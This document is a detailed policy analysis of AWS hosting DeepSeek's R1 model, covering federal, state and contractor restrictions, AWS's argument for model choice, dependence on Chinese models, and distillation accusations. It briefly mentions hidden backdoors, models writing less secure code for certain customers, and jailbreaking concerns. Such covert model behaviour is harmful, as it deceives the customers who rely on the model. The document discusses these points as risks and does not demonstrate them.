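In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the order as a ban on "DeepSeek technology" and called DeepSeek "a dangerous AI model". His wording suggests the broad reading, but he did not write the order. CISA could settle the question by publishing guidance or its decisions on exceptions.

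Under the broad reading, CAISI would seem to need an exception to keep running downloaded DeepSeek weights in its tests, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency.

### What contractors must do

An order under the 2018 law does not bind private companies in general. Federal regulations (eCFR) require companies to remove a product only to the extent that an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors.

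A standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars contractors from supplying products covered by an applicable order or using them to perform the contract. Contractors must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* by the law firm PilieroMazza. The firm was writing about an earlier order that applied to intelligence agencies and targeted the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis.

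That order exposed a gap that matters for AI. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review complained that the clause does not define "use", so contractors have to guess what it prohibits. If an engineer asks R1 to explain an error message while working on a federal project, it is unclear whether the contractor has "used" R1 in performing the contract. The contractor has more clearly used R1 if it runs inside the product the agency receives.

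The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has added its own clause for AI contracts. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and applies when an agency buys a language model or a product that has one as an important feature. It does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

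The GSA clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. R1 fits that description. A fully open model's training code and data must also be public. The main contractor need not pass the clause's rules on foreign control down to subcontractors for fully open models, Will reported, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

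According to Holland & Knight (2026), GSA's June draft favored models that an American company develops, manages and operates, and barred companies under the influence of an adversary government from developing or operating the core model. R1 on Bedrock would meet the operator requirement because AWS runs it, but it would fail the developer requirement if GSA counts DeepSeek as such a company. GSA changed parts of the draft before issuing the final clause, so contractors need to check the current criteria.

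Nvidia executive Bruce Andrews objected to this approach over the summer, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." R1 on Bedrock would be acceptable under that principle because the data stays with AWS. GSA moved partly toward this principle by limiting the clause to subcontractors that handle government data, but it kept its terms on foreign control.

### Pending bills and private use

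The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, whose Senate version is S. 765, has not become law. It would direct the White House budget office to write standards within 60 days for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies' systems. It defines DeepSeek as the DeepSeek application and successor services from High Flyer, so it would probably not cover R1 on Bedrock. For civilian agencies, the act would now add little to the DHS order, except that a later administration could not repeal a statute on its own.

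Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would go further. In October 2026 he said it would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. This would affect AWS's government customers more than another ban on DeepSeek, because the DHS order does not name the developers of the other Chinese models on Bedrock, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

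None of these measures restricts ordinary private use. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) pointed out that the DHS order does not ban businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a June 2026 post on a finance blog, reported that the government had also held off putting DeepSeek on the Commerce Department's Entity List. That list restricts exports to the companies on it, so a listing would make it harder for DeepSeek to get American technology. It would not obviously stop AWS from running weights it already has, since AWS sends nothing to DeepSeek.

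### The same request from four users

Suppose that in December 2026 four people each ask the managed R1 on Bedrock to summarize the same supplier's manual. All four had used R1 before AWS closed it to new customers in September.

The first works at a private startup with no government business. The request is legal, and none of the restrictions above applies. If the startup sells the tool to a federal agency, the DHS order and GSA's clause become relevant.

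An employee of a civilian agency, such as the Department of Agriculture, should treat use of R1 on Bedrock as barred unless CISA has granted an exception. The meaning of "DeepSeek implementations" is somewhat uncertain, but an agency that allowed this use would be relying on the narrowest reading of the order. The question may never arise for an agency that restricts its staff to GovCloud, AWS's separate Regions for government work, because AWS does not offer the managed R1 there.

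Section 1532 bars a defense contractor from using R1 to summarize a manual for work on a defense contract unless the Defense Department has granted a waiver, even if AWS hosts the model. It does not bar the same request for a separate commercial product. Cases are harder to judge when an engineer might use the summary for both products, or when the company runs R1 inside an office tool that everyone uses. A contractor can avoid these questions by blocking DeepSeek's models for the whole company.

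The answer is least certain for the Virginia state employee. On a state laptop or the state's network, the order bars the request if "DeepSeek's AI" means the model, but not if it means DeepSeek's own app or service. The governor's complaints about jailbreaking and harmful prompts favor the first reading, so the employee would be wise to ask the agency's technology office before sending it. This assumes the order is still in force after Virginia's change of governor in January 2026. The order does not bar the request if it is sent from a personal laptop on a home connection, though the agency may have other rules about putting its documents into outside services.

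## AWS's case for letting customers choose, and the objections to it

AWS can legally sell R1 to private companies, so offering it was a business decision. AWS executives defended it in early 2025 by arguing that customers need many models to choose from. Critics have since raised two objections that hosting R1 in the US does not address. They say that American companies will come to depend on cheap Chinese models, and that DeepSeek built its models by copying American ones.

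### The argument for choice

AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote on LinkedIn in the week of the launch that AWS had "always believed that no single model is right for every use case". He said customers should test new models as they appear and "pick the best ones based on their unique needs". CRN's *AWS Adds DeepSeek's R1 AI Model To Amazon Bedrock, SageMaker* (2025) quotes the post.

"It's all about model choice," AWS director Ankur Mehrotra said in an interview the day after the launch (Del Rey, 2025, *Amazon is jumping on the DeepSeek wave*). He compared R1, whose written-out reasoning takes time but may make its answers more accurate, with Amazon's own Nova models, which answer much faster. By that logic, a company might use R1 for hard mathematics and Nova for a customer-service chat where people expect quick replies.

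On Amazon's February 6 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said he expected "a lot of leapfrogging" between AI developers and thought virtually all big generative AI applications would use several types of model, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Pledges $26B Quarterly for GenAI and Retail Overhaul* (2025). If the leading developer keeps changing, a customer tied to one developer will often lack the best model.

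AWS made its safety argument mostly in its product announcements, where it promised not to share customers' data with model developers. This is a good reason to use R1 on Bedrock instead of DeepSeek's app, but not to choose R1 over an American model on Bedrock, because AWS makes the same promise for both models.

Garman, Mehrotra and Jassy talked about choice in these statements. They did not call AWS "neutral", which would have been a stronger claim, since a company can offer other companies' models and still promote its own. The closest thing to a claim of neutrality came from an unnamed executive at an AWS partner, who told CRN that "Amazon will host the hottest AI models in the market". CRN took this to include other companies' models as well as Amazon's own.

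### Amazon's own interests

AWS rents out computing power, so it can profit from almost any popular model. On the February call, Jassy argued that when AI gets cheaper, companies build things they could not afford before and spend more in total. GeekWire (2025) reported that Amazon was on course to spend more than $100 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly for AI capacity at AWS. A free model that attracts customers helps AWS use that capacity.

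However, Amazon has reasons to prefer some choices over others. It sells its own Nova models and is a major investor in Anthropic, which offers its Claude models on Bedrock and uses Amazon's Trainium chips. When a customer picks Claude over R1, Amazon can benefit as host, investor and chip supplier.

Customers can choose only from the models AWS offers, and AWS also decides how easy each one is to use. Customers had to wait more than five weeks after the January launch before they could pay for the full R1 by the token, and AWS has set an end date for that service. Neither the delay nor the end date looks like an attempt to hold R1 back, since R1 is hard to run and AWS is retiring many Western models on the same day.

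In March 2025, Business Insider reported that Amazon had instructed staff in internal guidelines to raise DeepSeek's privacy risks and suggest Nova. Promoting Nova is ordinary salesmanship and fits with offering a choice. The privacy warning is fair for DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, but using it against R1 on Bedrock would contradict AWS's promise that DeepSeek never receives customers' data.

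A bigger weakness in Garman's argument is that it leaves the judging to customers. A company can easily compare two models' prices and speed and, with some effort, their answers. But few companies can check whether a model writes less secure code for certain customers, and almost none could find a well-hidden backdoor, so having more models to choose from doesn't help most of them avoid these problems.

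### Microsoft's answer to the Senate

Microsoft has distinguished more sharply between DeepSeek's app and its model. On May 8, 2025, Senator Jacky Rosen, a Democrat who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, how to approach models from adversary countries. Smith answered that DeepSeek had produced two things, an app and an open model, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

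Smith said Microsoft does not let its employees use the DeepSeek app and kept it out of its app store because of data going back to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. But because the model was open, he said, Microsoft could "go in it, analyze it, and change the code in the model" to remove harmful side effects.

The distinction is sound for data but less so for propaganda, because at least some of R1's censorship is in the weights. Smith described the fix imprecisely, since changing a model's behavior usually means training it further, not editing code. He did not say which side effects Microsoft had removed or how it had checked, and Rosen moved on to another subject. A month later, Microsoft was telling customers to use filters with R1's update because the update had scored poorly on safety.

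By 2026 Microsoft was testing DeepSeek V4 as a possible cheaper option for Copilot Cowork, an AI agent for office work that ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026). Some users were giving the agent hundreds of tasks a week, and Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said that "the costs can go very high". Microsoft said it had already trained the model further to reduce bias, and that it would host it on Azure and make it optional for customers. Putting a Chinese model into its own product would give Microsoft more responsibility for the model's behavior than listing it in a catalog does. The plan also supports Jassy's prediction that large applications would mix models.

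### Dependence on Chinese models

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published the fullest version of the dependence objection on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese AI to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" it.

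The chairmen think AI could be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. They also think China is pursuing a deliberate strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These statements are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but whether the strategy is working depends on how widely American companies use the models and how easily they could stop.

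Chinese open models are widely used. According to the House report, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), they accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a hobbyist may download ten models without using any, and a host can serve thousands of customers from a single download.

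The House investigators' case studies are more informative. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based providers' machines, an arrangement similar to R1 on AWS. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, which supports the chairmen's point about tracing.

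DoorDash gave the committees the best evidence on how hard it is to switch models. It had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing. It said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That takes real work, but much less than replacing equipment on cell towers across the country. DoorDash had a reason to play down its dependence when answering Congress, though, and companies with fewer engineers might take longer.

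The main reply to the dependence objection is that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so AWS could keep running R1 even if Beijing banned all AI exports. Customers of the managed version have more reason to worry about AWS, which has already scheduled that version's shutdown.

But this reply applies only to the models a company already has. R1 was impressive in January 2025 but is far behind the best models now, so a company that relies on cheap Chinese AI needs a steady supply of new releases, which Beijing could stop. In the summer of 2026, Chinese officials talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026). When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model that July, Dean Ball,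 a former White House AI adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed open weights for such a capable model, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

A cutoff would leave American companies with aging models, which would give them a reason to switch. Switching would be expensive for companies that had built a business on low prices, but they would have time to do it because the old models would keep working.

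### Who gets paid

An American host that runs R1 pays DeepSeek nothing. Companies that run Chinese models themselves often pay the developers nothing either. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to the House report.

This may not last. The chairmen found that newer licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, and a cloud company the size of AWS would likely be one of them. DeepSeek cannot add such terms to copies of R1 it has already released under the MIT license, but developers can add them to future models. It is unclear how much money they will make this way. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, published in December 2025, described several strategies for building a business on free models and called their long-term prospects uncertain.

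China may also benefit in ways that do not involve payment. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that cheap open models help China put AI into its factories and logistics networks, which then produce data for improving the models. US hosting adds little to this cycle, because prompts sent to Bedrock do not reach Chinese developers. Hosting probably helps those developers' reputations, though, and it encourages American programmers to build tools around their models.

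### Distillation of American models

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

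The allegations are awkward for Amazon because in August 2026 Bedrock offered models from five of the six companies, all except StepFun. The agencies listed Claude among the targets of all six. If the agencies are right, Amazon was earning money from models partly copied from those of Anthropic, a company it had invested in.

The agencies also said DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1 and V3, the model R1 is built on. They called the widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained this way. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, described this as a direct attack on the figure that had made DeepSeek famous. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, so it never covered the full cost of R1.

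The agencies' evidence is weaker for the version of R1 that AWS hosts. They listed 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but most of these came out after DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Claude 3.7 came out that February and GPT-5 in August, so neither could have helped to train the original R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, which doesn't seem to fit even the agencies' own dates. The agencies may have been counting later updates to R1 and V3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been sources for the original R1.

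The Select Committee's April 2025 report had already pointed to OpenAI's models. A year later, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. That is consistent with distillation, but V3 could also have learned this from ChatGPT answers posted online. DeepSeek therefore seems likely to have used some OpenAI outputs, but how much they contributed to R1 is unknown.

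Defenders of Chinese models reply that distillation is common. The agencies themselves called it "a legitimate and useful technique". DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama, and an American startup has distilled a DeepSeek model for financial work. But DeepSeek's license allows others to distill its models, and the defenders' reply doesn't address the agencies' charge of deception. The agencies say the Chinese companies broke American developers' terms of use and used networks of proxies to get around geographic restrictions.

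Some of the exchange is also voluntary. The House chairmen cited a Forbes report that American data-labeling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs.

Even if the accusation is true, AWS did not break the terms of use itself, and it pays DeepSeek nothing. The remaining objection is about fairness. American developers have to recover the cost of their research, and a cloud company undercuts them by offering a copy of their work that it got for free and charging only for computing. Removing R1 from Bedrock would end AWS's part in this, but anyone could still download the weights.

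Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This had not happened by July, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every rival on a leaderboard for one kind of web programming. The security agencies said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

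The agencies recommended three immediate steps for American AI companies: detecting suspicious use, subtly altering their answers to suspected distillers, and sharing information with one another and with cloud platforms. None involves taking Chinese models off American clouds. The agencies also named cloud providers as one route by which Chinese companies reach American models, which makes AWS's sale of Claude more relevant to preventing distillation than its hosting of R1.

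### American alternatives and the House recommendations

The House chairmen's findings partly supported AWS's argument. They found that companies choose Chinese models for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both price and performance. The best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A catalog without Chinese models would be much worse for a company that wants cheap weights it can customize.

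In July 2026 CNBC reported, in a passage quoted on Slashdot, that two American executives, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy, were promoting Chinese models as a way to cut costs. They were speaking as customers, and lower costs do not address the security concerns. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks businesses are making a predictable mistake. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

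The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight AI initiative, which would give customers another choice without removing any. A bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

They also want an "AI bill of materials", which would list the AI components in a product, and a standard for recording where a model came from. AWS already lists R1 under DeepSeek's name, so these rules would matter more for customers who sell products built on R1 under another name. The Cursor case suggests that the rules would give buyers information they cannot easily find now.

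The bans the chairmen propose would cost AWS more. One would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, extending the existing restrictions on DeepSeek to Qwen, Kimi and the other Chinese models on Bedrock. The other would keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, even at private companies that have no government contracts. A power company, for example, could no longer use R1 on Bedrock to help control its grid, though it could presumably still use it to draft marketing emails.

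None of the recommendations that Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe would stop AWS from offering Chinese models to ordinary businesses. AWS even sells models from Z.AI (the chairmen use its Chinese name, Zhipu), which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The list restricts exports but doesn't restrict the use of weights that are already published.
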